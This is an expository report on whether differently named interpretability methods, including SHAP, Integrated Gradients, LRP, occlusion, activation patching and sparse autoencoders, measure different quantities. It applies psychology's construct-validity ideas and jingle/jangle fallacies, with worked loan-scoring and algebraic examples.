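# Do differently named interpretability methods measure different things? Construct validity for attribution and feature visualization

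## Interpretability methods, naming errors and the idea of construct validity

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but that procedure sets the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. Researchers have therefore devised methods that present the network's computations in a form people can inspect. Attribution methods give each input feature or internal component a score for its contribution to an output. Feature visualizations are synthesized or selected images that researchers use to show what one part of a network responds to.

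The names of these methods are a poor guide to what they compute, because some methods with different names return the same numbers and some with the same name return different ones. Psychologists had the same problem with mental tests at the start of the twentieth century. Over the following decades they developed ways to establish what a test measures, and much of that work also applies to neural networks.

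### What the main methods report

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network takes 26 numbers about each applicant: income, repayment record (the share of past debts paid on time) and the account balance in each of the last 24 months. It returns a single score, and the bank lends when the score is high enough. The bank turns down an applicant, who wants to know how income affected the decision.

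The simplest answer is the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to income at this applicant's figures. It measures how fast the score would rise if income increased slightly and nothing else changed. In an image classifier, the same calculation gives a slope for every pixel, and researchers display these slopes as a saliency map. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the applicant's actual income, so the result depends on both the income and the network's sensitivity to it.

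The slope at a single point can be misleading because, if the loan score stops rising with income above some level, an applicant beyond that level gets a slope of zero, even though income may have raised their score a great deal up to that level. Integrated Gradients addresses this by using a reference input that stands for "feature absent". For the bank, it might be an applicant with zeros throughout, or the average applicant. The method averages the income slope along a straight line from the reference to the real applicant, then multiplies that average by the difference in income between the two. The resulting scores for all 26 inputs add up to the difference between the two applicants' loan scores.

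Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output score. It divides the score among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer down, and continues until it reaches the inputs. The size of each share depends on how much the neuron receiving it contributed to the neuron above. The total stays the same at every layer, so the inputs' shares add up to the score.

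Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It replaces income with a filler value, runs the network again and records how far the score drops. In a photograph, the filler can be a grey square. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates many altered copies of the applicant, runs them through the network and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most emphasis to the copies closest to the original. The weight on income in that sum is LIME's score for income.

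Shapley-value methods come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and researchers apply it to a network by treating the inputs as the team and the score as the winnings. The method adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the score changes when it adds income. The Shapley value of income is the average of that change over every possible order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. The bank's 26 inputs form some 67 million subsets, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. The best-known family of such estimators is called SHAP.

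Class activation maps are used with convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along an ordered input such as an image or, here, the 24 monthly balances. The method records where each filter in the last convolutional layer responded, weights each record by that filter's importance for the output, and adds the weighted records. The resulting map shows roughly which stretch of months, or which patch of a photograph, counted towards the decision. It cannot show whether income mattered, because income is not part of the sequence.

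Activation patching measures how a network's internal parts affect its output. An activation is the value a neuron or layer takes during one run. A researcher might run the network on an accepted and a refused applicant, copy one layer's activations from the accepted applicant's run into the refused applicant's run, and measure how far the score rises. A large rise suggests that the layer carries some of the information that distinguishes the two applicants.

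A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train to represent a network's activations using a few active items from a large learned dictionary. One item might be active only for applicants whose balances fall month after month. An SAE supplies candidate units but doesn't assign them credit for a decision, so researchers use patching or gradients to score them. A "unit" here is any neuron, channel, direction or learned dictionary item whose role someone wants to explain.

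Feature visualization describes what a unit responds to. A researcher either searches for the artificial balance history that activates the unit most or finds the real applicants whose histories do, and plots the result. The plot describes how the unit responds across possible inputs, but does not show whether the unit mattered for the applicant the bank refused.

Each of these families includes many methods. Sarpong and Commey assembled 105 works on attribution to individual inputs, 56 of which introduce a method. They chose the works to build a taxonomy, not to count every method, and included almost no research on networks' internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys that research in nearly 130 pages, covering SAEs, close relatives such as transcoders and crosscoders, and five other ways of extracting features. The number of methods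 may differ from the number of distinct quantities they estimate. Methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction, and Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

### Jingle and jangle

The crowding is worse in psychology. Wulff and Mata (2025) report in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* that the American Psychological Association's database of tests holds more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, most of them rarely used. A construct is the property that a measurement is meant to capture, such as anxiety or the influence of income on a loan score.

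In 1904 Edward Thorndike described one of the resulting mistakes, the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the converse, the jangle fallacy, which is to assume that two measures capture different things because their names differ. According to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024), both men blamed a vague connection between psychological theory and how researchers apply it in their studies.

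Different tests often share a name, and *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* notes that one database contains fifteen called "job satisfaction scale". Tests with the same name can measure different things, as in a case that Lee, Godwin and colleagues (2024) examined in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*. The Nelson-Denny and Wechsler test batteries each contain a part called reading comprehension. In the team's earlier studies, scores on the two parts correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The Nelson-Denny part uses non-fiction passages and silent reading. The Wechsler part mixes fiction, non-fiction and single sentences, and an examiner has people read some of it aloud. College students who had not seen the Nelson-Denny passages still answered 44 to 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing,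 so that test evidently draws on general knowledge as well.

Lee and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 91 readers under light and heavy comprehension demands. Nelson-Denny scores predicted differences in how readers adapted their pace, but Wechsler scores did not predict similar patterns. Noise may explain some of this gap, since the Wechsler part had low reliability in the study and a noisy test tends to correlate weakly with other measures. Still, two researchers who each picked one of these tests by its name could reach different conclusions.

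Kelley's example of jangle was "intelligence" and "achievement", and later evidence mostly supports him. In *Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?*, Kaufman, Reynolds and colleagues (2012) analysed two American samples, of 2,520 and 4,969 young people, who had taken both cognitive tests and tests of reading, writing and mathematics. After the statistical model had separated out measurement error, the general factor behind the cognitive tests correlated at 0.83 on average with the general factor behind the school tests, with values from 0.77 to 0.94. This means the two factors share about 69% of their variance. They are closely related, but a school that substituted one for the other would still misplace many children.

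Both fallacies have counterparts in interpretability, and SHAP values illustrate the jingle fallacy. Any Shapley-value method needs a rule for what value to give the network when income is treated as absent. One rule fills the gap with incomes drawn from other applicants, regardless of this applicant's balances. Another fills it with incomes that usually go with such balances. Data scientists call the results of both rules SHAP values, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the inputs are statistically independent of one another. Suppose the bank's network ignores income and uses only balances, and that people with high incomes tend to have high balances. The first rule gives income an attribution of exactly zero. The second gives it a nonzero attribution, because learning someone's income changes what one should expect about their balances and therefore about the network's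 output.

Integrated Gradients, introduced in 2017, is an example of jangle. With the same reference input, its formula is identical to the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists had long used to share out costs. An auditor who received one report under each name might count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

Psychologists have paid more attention to jangle than to jingle. One reason, according to *Beyond redundancy*, is that standard statistics are good at finding redundant measures, while different constructs that share a label tend to go unnoticed. Jingle is probably more dangerous for someone who has to rely on an explanation, because it can lead them to believe a false statement, whereas jangle makes the evidence for a true one look stronger than it is.

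### Construct validity

If a measure's name cannot be trusted, researchers need another way to establish what it captures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to do this. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that set out to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people, assumed to show up in test performance. Construct validation means defending the claim that a test measures such an attribute, and it is needed whenever no available criterion fully defines the attribute.

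Their worked example is an imaginary test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the same correlation would fit other readings, such as that X might measure academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Confidence in the anxiety reading grows with the whole pattern, including the lack of correlation where theory predicted none.

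Like anxiety, the influence of income on a loan score has no known correct value to check a measurement against, and each attribution method defines it by its own operation. When two methods disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the fault lies with either method or with the construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem for pairs of tests. They also hold that one test can stand in for another only if the two correlate so highly that almost no reliable variation in either is independent of the other. Intelligence and achievement, which correlate at 0.83, would not meet this condition.

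The rest of this report relies on three terms, each of which can be illustrated with temperature. The first, reliability, is the share of the variation in a score that is not measurement noise. A thermometer dipped twice into the same bath should give the same reading both times. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same applicant gives somewhat different scores. Its reliability is high if those differences are small compared with the differences between applicants.

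Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same construct agree. A mercury thermometer and an electronic probe depend on different physical effects, so their agreement is evidence that both measure temperature. If a researcher treats both occlusion and Integrated Gradients as measures of how much income influenced the score, the two methods should rank applicants similarly.

Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs do not correlate strongly. A thermometer would be of little use if its readings followed the humidity of the room as closely as they followed other thermometers. Suppose the bank's network also output an interest rate, and used income quite differently for it than for the loan decision. A method that gave income nearly the same scores for both outputs would be measuring something other than influence, perhaps just the size of each applicant's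 income.

Temperature also shows how a field can begin without a sound criterion. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved better than touch, as observers agreed on its readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer. A researcher's impression that a saliency map "looks right" has about the same standing as touch did. It may be enough to start developing a method, but it is weak evidence afterwards.

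### Why agreement is not enough

Convergent validity, the agreement of several methods on a result, is not enough reason to trust that result. Campbell and Fiske (1959) explain why in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Every test combines a trait with a method, and people's scores vary with both. Two tests can therefore agree because they share a method, whatever traits they were meant to measure.

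One of their illustrations uses data that Kelley and a co-author published in 1934 on the courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive of schoolchildren. When classmates rated one another, the ratings of these four traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. But the classmates' ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings seem to have recorded a general good or bad impression four times, which would have looked like impressive agreement to anyone who saw only the ratings.

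The other illustration is a test that failed because it correlated too highly with a test of a different trait. In 1936 Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, compared a test of "social intelligence" with a test of general mental alertness. Three subtests of social intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. But the social subtest on comprehension correlated at 0.48 with the mental alertness test's comprehension subtest, and the social subtest on recognizing mental states correlated at 0.47 with its vocabulary subtest. The data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers must measure more than one trait by more than one method, and they proposed a table of correlations for the results, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

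They also placed reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. On that scale, comparing two runs of Integrated Gradients, one averaging the slope at 50 points along the line and the other at 100, tests little more than reliability. Agreement between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients is somewhat better evidence, though both start from the same slopes and could share the same defect. Occlusion uses no slopes, so its agreement with either method is more independent evidence. Even that agreement needs an explanation, because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out, indicators may agree because they share a bias, and their agreement supports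 validity only with a substantive account of why they measure the intended property. Researchers have begun to use the same two checks elsewhere in AI evaluation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks.

Researchers who study networks have an advantage over psychologists. They can read every weight, rerun the same input a thousand times, change one activation and nothing else, or plant a fault and see which methods find it. This lets them use algebra or direct experiments to answer some questions that psychologists can only approach through correlations.

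### What an auditor needs to know

Suppose an auditor must check the bank's explanations of a network with only two inputs, income and repayment record. The score is the product of the two, so an applicant with a value of 1 on each scores 1. Sarpong and Commey use this function to show that two explanations can differ without either being wrong.

| Method | Score for income | Score for repayment record | Meaning of the income score |
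|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | A small rise in income raises the score by the same amount |
| Occlusion, with 0 as filler | 1 | 1 | Without income the whole score disappears |
| Integrated Gradients, compared with an applicant who has 0 on both | 1/2 | 1/2 | Income accounts for half the distance from that applicant |
| Integrated Gradients, compared with an applicant who has the same income and 0 for repayment record | 0 | 1 | Income accounts for none of the distance, since the two incomes are equal |

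Two consultants can both write "the model relied on income" after measuring different things. One runs occlusion and finds that the score would fall to zero without income. The other runs Integrated Gradients against an all-zero reference applicant and finds that income receives half the credit under that method's rule for dividing it. A third consultant, who chose a reference applicant with the same income, reports that income played no part. All three calculations are correct, and which one is relevant to the audit depends on the question. If a refused applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have helped, the gradient is relevant. If the complaint is that a neighbour got the loan, the neighbour is the natural reference input. The auditor needs to know the method and its settings before using the sentence "the model relied on income" to answer either question.

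Sorting the methods therefore starts with the estimand, the exact quantity that a method's score is supposed to estimate, written as a formula or an intervention. Algebra can then show which methods are identical, and those pairs need no experiment. The next step is to measure noise, because an unreliable score cannot agree closely with anything. Researchers can then test whether methods with the same target agree and whether methods with different targets give different results. The metrics used to grade explanations are also measurements and need the same scrutiny. Images and verbal descriptions of units need separate treatment, since they have to be compared by what they lead people to believe about a unit. Trials in which people use a method to find a planted fault, predict a network's behaviour or change it then provide a criterion from outside the methods. These results give an analyst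 grounds to merge two methods, rename one or retire it, and to tell an auditor which conclusions a reported explanation supports.

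## Stating what each method is supposed to measure

The three consultants who examined the two-input network disagreed because each computed a different number and described it in the same words. Writing down the estimand first prevents this. The description should be complete enough that someone else with the same network would get the same number, apart from sampling error. This requires five decisions, shown here for two methods the bank might use.

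| Decision | Occlusion of income | Patching of the network's third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | The loan score, before the bank applies its cut-off | The loan score, before the bank applies its cut-off |
| Comparison | The same applicant with an average income | The refused applicant's ordinary run |
| Intervention | Overwrite the income input and leave the other 25 alone | Copy in the third layer's activations from an accepted applicant's run |
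| Population | The one applicant who complained | All pairs of an accepted and a refused applicant from last year |
| Model or world | The model | The model |

Neither column supports a claim about the world, such as that people with higher incomes repay more reliably.

When the population contains more than one input, the estimand is an average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as θ = E[Y(X, I)], where X is an input and I is an intervention, each drawn from its own stated distribution, and Y is the result of one trial. In patching, Y can be the share of the gap between two inputs' scores that the patch closes. If the refused applicant scores 0.2, the accepted one 0.8 and the patched run 0.5, then Y = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

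The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of inputs. One of Asiaee's tests checks whether a simplified model still behaves like the original when the experimenter swaps some internal values for values from another input. Swapping each value with probability 0.1 tests agreement under mild disturbance, while a probability of 0.5 tests it under far more severe disturbance, so good results at the two settings support different claims.

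For attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey break the comparison and the intervention down into five mathematical choices: the meaning of "absent", the reference input, the path from the reference to the real input, the distribution of altered copies, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. SHAP depends mainly on the meaning of "absent", Integrated Gradients on the reference and the path, LIME on the altered copies, and LRP on the rule for passing credit back. Until an author states the relevant choices, nobody can prove that two methods coincide. Extra computation doesn't remove this need, because running LIME with more copies only gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity. Changing the filler in occlusion, however, changes the quantity being estimated.

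### One function, two sets of Shapley values

The two rules for filling in an absent input can give different Shapley values even for a simple function. Suppose a network returns the first of its two inputs, so f(x1, x2) = x1. Across applicants, both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One applicant has a value of 1 on both inputs. The network's output is 1 for this applicant and 0 on average, so the two Shapley values must sum to the difference, which is 1.

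The calculation requires the expected output for every possible set of present inputs. Absent inputs are drawn either independently of the present ones or conditionally on them.

| Inputs present | Expected output, independent draws | Expected output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x2 is present alone. An applicant with x2 = 1 has an expected x1 of 0.8, and the conditional version uses this. In both versions, if x1 enters first, it adds 1 and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 enters first, it adds 0 with independent draws, leaving 1 for x1, and 0.8 with conditional draws, leaving 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives (1, 0) with independent draws and (0.6, 0.4) with conditional draws, and each pair adds up to 1.

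*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the theorem advocates of Shapley values often cite doesn't determine how to fill in the column of expected outputs. The theorem establishes that, once the column is given, only one rule for computing scores from it satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. One axiom requires a score of zero for an input that never makes a difference to that column. Here x2 affects the conditional column even though it never affects f, so its score of 0.4 breaks no axiom.

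They found the same effect in a linear model trained on real data from diabetes patients. The model gave a nonzero weight to only three of the ten features, but the conditional calculation assigned nonzero scores to the other seven. The calculation was also sensitive to sparse data. If each of a patient's values occurs nowhere else in the training data, knowing any one of them identifies that patient, and all ten features receive equal scores. Pooling patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

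The name SHAP has been ambiguous since it was introduced. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee defined the expected output conditionally in 2017 but suggested a computation that doesn't match that definition. Many researchers now write "marginal" for independent draws and "conditional" for the alternative. Even so, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves out the marginal one.

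A third label, "interventional", also has two meanings. Sarpong and Commey use it as a synonym for marginal. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for draws that follow the causal structure of the data. If a common cause drives both inputs, as in an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the two meanings give the same scores, because setting x2 by hand doesn't change x1. But if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected x1 to 0.8. The "interventional" Shapley values are then (1, 0) under the marginal meaning and (0.6, 0.4) under the causal one.

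*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) proposes separating a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Typing a different income into the bank's system doesn't change the balances in the other fields, even if income affects balances in life. On this view, independent draws are correct for a question about the algorithm. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and they contrast credit risk with biological discovery. An applicant who is refused credit needs to know how the network treats its inputs. A biologist may use a model mainly to find genes associated with a disease, and a gene that the model ignored can still be informative.

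The conditional version is also useful in lending. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where neighbourhood stands in for race in a lender's decisions. A conditional score for race can expose this proxy, which a marginal score would miss. The drawback of conditional draws is that they require a second model of how the inputs relate to one another, while independent draws test the network on input combinations that may never occur. However, only the marginal score of zero is correct as a measure of whether the model relied on x2.

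### Inputs that help without being informative

Readers can still mistake a score from the marginal version for a fact about the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* with suppressor variables, which are inputs that improve a model's predictions despite being unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but normal blood pressure varies with age. A model that predicts the disease well uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

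The following example is adapted from one of theirs. Half the patients are ill, coded +1, and half are healthy, coded −1. Age shifts blood pressure by −3, −1, 1 or 3 units, equally often and independently of illness. The blood pressure reading is the sum of the illness code and the age shift, so a model that subtracts the age shift from the reading is always right. For an ill patient with an age shift of 1, the reading is 2 and the model returns 2 − 1 = 1.

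Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with zeros as the reference, and marginal Shapley values all give blood pressure a score of 2 and age a score of −1. A doctor might wrongly conclude from these scores that this patient's age protects against the disease. Conditional Shapley values are 1/2 for each input, because a blood pressure reading of 2 could also come from a healthy patient with an age shift of 3, and only the two inputs together determine the diagnosis. From those scores, the doctor might wrongly conclude that age adds to the risk.

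Even "the model uses age" has more than one meaning here. Changing only the age field changes the output. If the patient actually grows older, the reading also changes and the output stays the same. Across the whole population, the output is unrelated to age. An auditor checking for discrimination has to decide which of these facts matters. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high score for a protected attribute may mean only that the model removes that attribute's influence from another input.

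They report that gradient-based methods, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all assign importance to suppressors, and they blame the habit of defining methods purely as algorithms. LIME's inventors, for example, never said which features would be correct to highlight, so importance came to mean whatever the algorithm computed. The criticism applies more strongly to people who use attributions for scientific discovery than to the methods themselves. If the estimand is the network's sensitivity to its age field, a nonzero score is correct, and an auditor needs that score to predict how a typing error in the field would affect the output.

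### The quantity measured and the quantity claimed

Research on a network's internal parts has a similar problem, often in the choice of verb. In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare the quantity a claim requires with the quantity the method identifies. They place claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

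Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is associated with that layer, but this does not show that the model uses the information. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has evidence that the intervention affects refusal for the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for example that a particular prompt that got past the model's defences would have failed if a certain activation had been different. It needs further assumptions about what stays fixed.

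Many papers claim more than their evidence supports by calling a set of components "the mechanism" after a patching experiment. Patching can show that changing those components is enough to shift the output on average. The word "the" also suggests that the behaviour depends on them and that no other set would suffice.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how common this is, using 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model working under human oversight, placed each claim on the ladder twice, once for its method and once for its wording. Probing with a classifier counted as association and activation patching as intervention. "Correlates with" went on the lowest rung, "mediates" on the middle one, and "encodes" and "the circuit" on the top one. The wording ranked higher than the method in 53.5% of the claims they could score (95% confidence interval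 roughly 44 to 63%). The rate averaged 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers.

These percentages depend considerably on the coding. Leaving out gaps that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowers the overall figure to 47.0%. When the same language model repeated the work from a fixed prompt, it found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. Seven models agreed moderately about the wording, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 the team had set in advance. The paper is also inconsistent about one of its main examples. Its codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, two rungs above what a probing paper can support, but its checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which probing can support.

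The team presents the result as a measure of how readers could misread a claim, not as evidence that the findings are wrong. The result does show that researchers in the field don't agree on what its verbs mean.

Another paper titled *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) adds that a good test score does not remove the need for assumptions. For instance, patching supports a claim about the model's normal pathway only if the patch hasn't switched on a parallel pathway that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in ten papers, although six discussed some of them. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the body of each paper.

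The name of the research field does not identify an estimand either. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that finds the causal steps inside a network between input and output. A looser technical meaning covers any study of weights or activations. The term can also mean work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about the risks of AI. In its fourth meaning, it covers all interpretability research.

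Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, yet researchers in the mechanistic community now use gradient-based attribution too. In one popular guide to the field, activation patching counts as mechanistic, but the paper credited with the technique does not. An auditor who reads "mechanistic analysis" in a report therefore cannot assume that the analysis involved intervening on the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention "feature" as another overloaded word. In the bank's case, it could mean an input such as income or an item in an SAE's dictionary.

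### Three accounts of validity

After writing down an estimand, a researcher still has to say what would count as evidence that a method measures it. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts from psychology of what counts as such evidence. The accounts lead to different experiments, as an example from the bank shows. Suppose a researcher has labelled one item in an SAE's dictionary "falling balances".

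In the nomological account, which Cronbach and Meehl illustrated with test X, a construct gets its meaning from a web of predicted relations. The researcher would write down some predictions in advance. The item should be active for applicants whose balances fall and inactive for those whose balances are low but steady. Removing it should raise the scores of applicants with falling balances and leave other scores unchanged.

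Samuel Messick proposed the argument-based account in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. In this account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so the researcher must defend every step from the measurement to the decision. The bank might infer from "removing this item raised 500 applicants' scores" that "falling balances lowered those scores", and then that "the reason in our refusal letters is accurate". The last step needs evidence that the 500 applicants resemble the people who receive the letters, which further work on the SAE would not provide.

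Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account of validity requires that the property being measured exist and that variation in it cause variation in the measurement. To test the second condition for a network that relies on falling balances, a researcher could retrain it to rely less on them and check whether their measured effect shrinks.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning. Nobody has shown that reasoning is a single internal property of a language model, and interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. The argument-based account does not require such a property, but it does little to define reasoning.

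His preference does not apply to every interpretability claim. The causal account is easy to apply to the effect of overwriting one input, because that effect exists by construction and an experimenter can vary it. A label such as "honesty" for an SAE item is closer to Freiesleben's case and needs a web of predictions. An auditor who has to act on either kind of result also needs an argument connecting that result to the decision.

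### Known weights and competing explanations

Borrowing from psychology is useful here even though anxiety is hidden and a network's weights can all be read by anyone with access. Full access lets a researcher compute any quantity they choose, but they still have to establish which quantity a claim is about. Some estimands leave no latent trait to infer, such as the slope of the loan score with respect to income, which software can compute exactly. But the function f(x1, x2) = x1 is also known completely, and it still has two sets of Shapley values.

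Full access to a network also does not settle which algorithm it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit, or part of the network connecting inputs to output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that matched the activations.

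They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks for the first input without the second, or the second without the first. For each algorithm, they searched for placements, meaning sets of neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. They tested each placement by swapping internal values between runs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

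The counts exaggerate the variety somewhat, since two circuits that differ by one connection count as two, but the finding that two different algorithms fit the same network does not depend on the counting. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the networks had five neurons per hidden layer instead of two. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Large language models may behave differently, but nobody can search them exhaustively to find out.

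Even if several explanations always fit, validating one of them may still be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour or helps people control it. Researchers can also reduce the problem by choosing an estimand with a single answer. In Méloux and colleagues' network, "Which circuit computes XOR?" has no single answer, but "How far does accuracy fall if these two neurons are set to zero?" does. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers can then claim whatever all members of the set have in common, and write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

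Further experiments can rule out some of the remaining hypotheses. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) studied what researchers miss when they patch one component at a time. Suppose component B normally copies component A, and their values, b and a, are both 0. Under one hypothesis, the output equals b. Under a rival hypothesis, it equals b + a(b − a). Both hypotheses predict an output of 1 whether a researcher sets A to 1 and lets B follow or sets only B to 1. Their predictions differ when the researcher sets A to 1 and holds B at 0, where the first predicts 0 and the rival predicts −1.

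The team looked for such interactions in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and two newer Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interactions were more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched two components together. They then tested a published GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the median run, changing an upstream component altered the measured effect of a downstream one by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call this result exploratory, though a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. For that pair, the effect measured by patching one component is a good estimate of its effect after the other has changed. For pairs that nobody has patched together, the estimand should cover only the effect of changing one component while the rest of the network responds normally.

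## Checking whether two methods are the same mathematics

Once researchers have written two estimands as formulas, they can use algebra to check whether the methods are a jangle case. If the formulas are equal for every input and every network of a certain type, the methods always return the same scores on those networks, and an experiment comparing them could only test the software. Proving that two methods differ is easier than proving they are the same, because it takes only one input with different scores. Agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the next one.

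### Layer-wise relevance propagation as gradient times input

LRP divides a network's output among its neurons, layer by layer, while gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. ε-LRP, the basic version of LRP, gives the same scores as gradient times input in many networks, even though the procedures look unrelated. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves it again as part of expressing several methods in a common formula.

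A small network shows how this happens. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, and it subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's:

f = ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the neurons output 2.5 and 0.5, so f = 2. Both neurons are active near this point, so f equals (2a + b) − (a − b) = a + 2b. The slopes are 1 for a and 2 for b. Multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of (1, 1).

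ε-LRP starts from the output of 2 and gives each neuron the amount it contributed, which is 2.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The first neuron received 2 from a and 0.5 from b, so it passes back exactly those amounts. The second received 1 from a and −0.5 from b, a total of 0.5. Input a therefore accounts for 200% of that total and b for −100%, and their shares of the neuron's −0.5 are −1 and 0.5. Adding up gives 2 − 1 = 1 for a and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for b, the same scores as before.

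The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose neuron j receives the sum zⱼ of its weighted inputs wᵢⱼxᵢ and a constant called the bias, and outputs xⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). ε-LRP gives input i the fraction wᵢⱼxᵢ/zⱼ of the neuron's relevance Rⱼ. Write Rⱼ as xⱼmⱼ, so that mⱼ is the relevance per unit of activation. Input i then receives

xᵢ · wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ/zⱼ) · mⱼ

The ratio xⱼ/zⱼ is 1 when neuron j is active and 0 when it isn't, the same as the slope of ReLU. So ε-LRP computes mᵢ, the relevance per unit of input i, by multiplying each mⱼ by a weight and a slope and summing over the neurons j. The chain rule computes a gradient the same way. Both calculations start from 1 at the output, so m equals the gradient at every layer, and the final score xᵢmᵢ is gradient times input.

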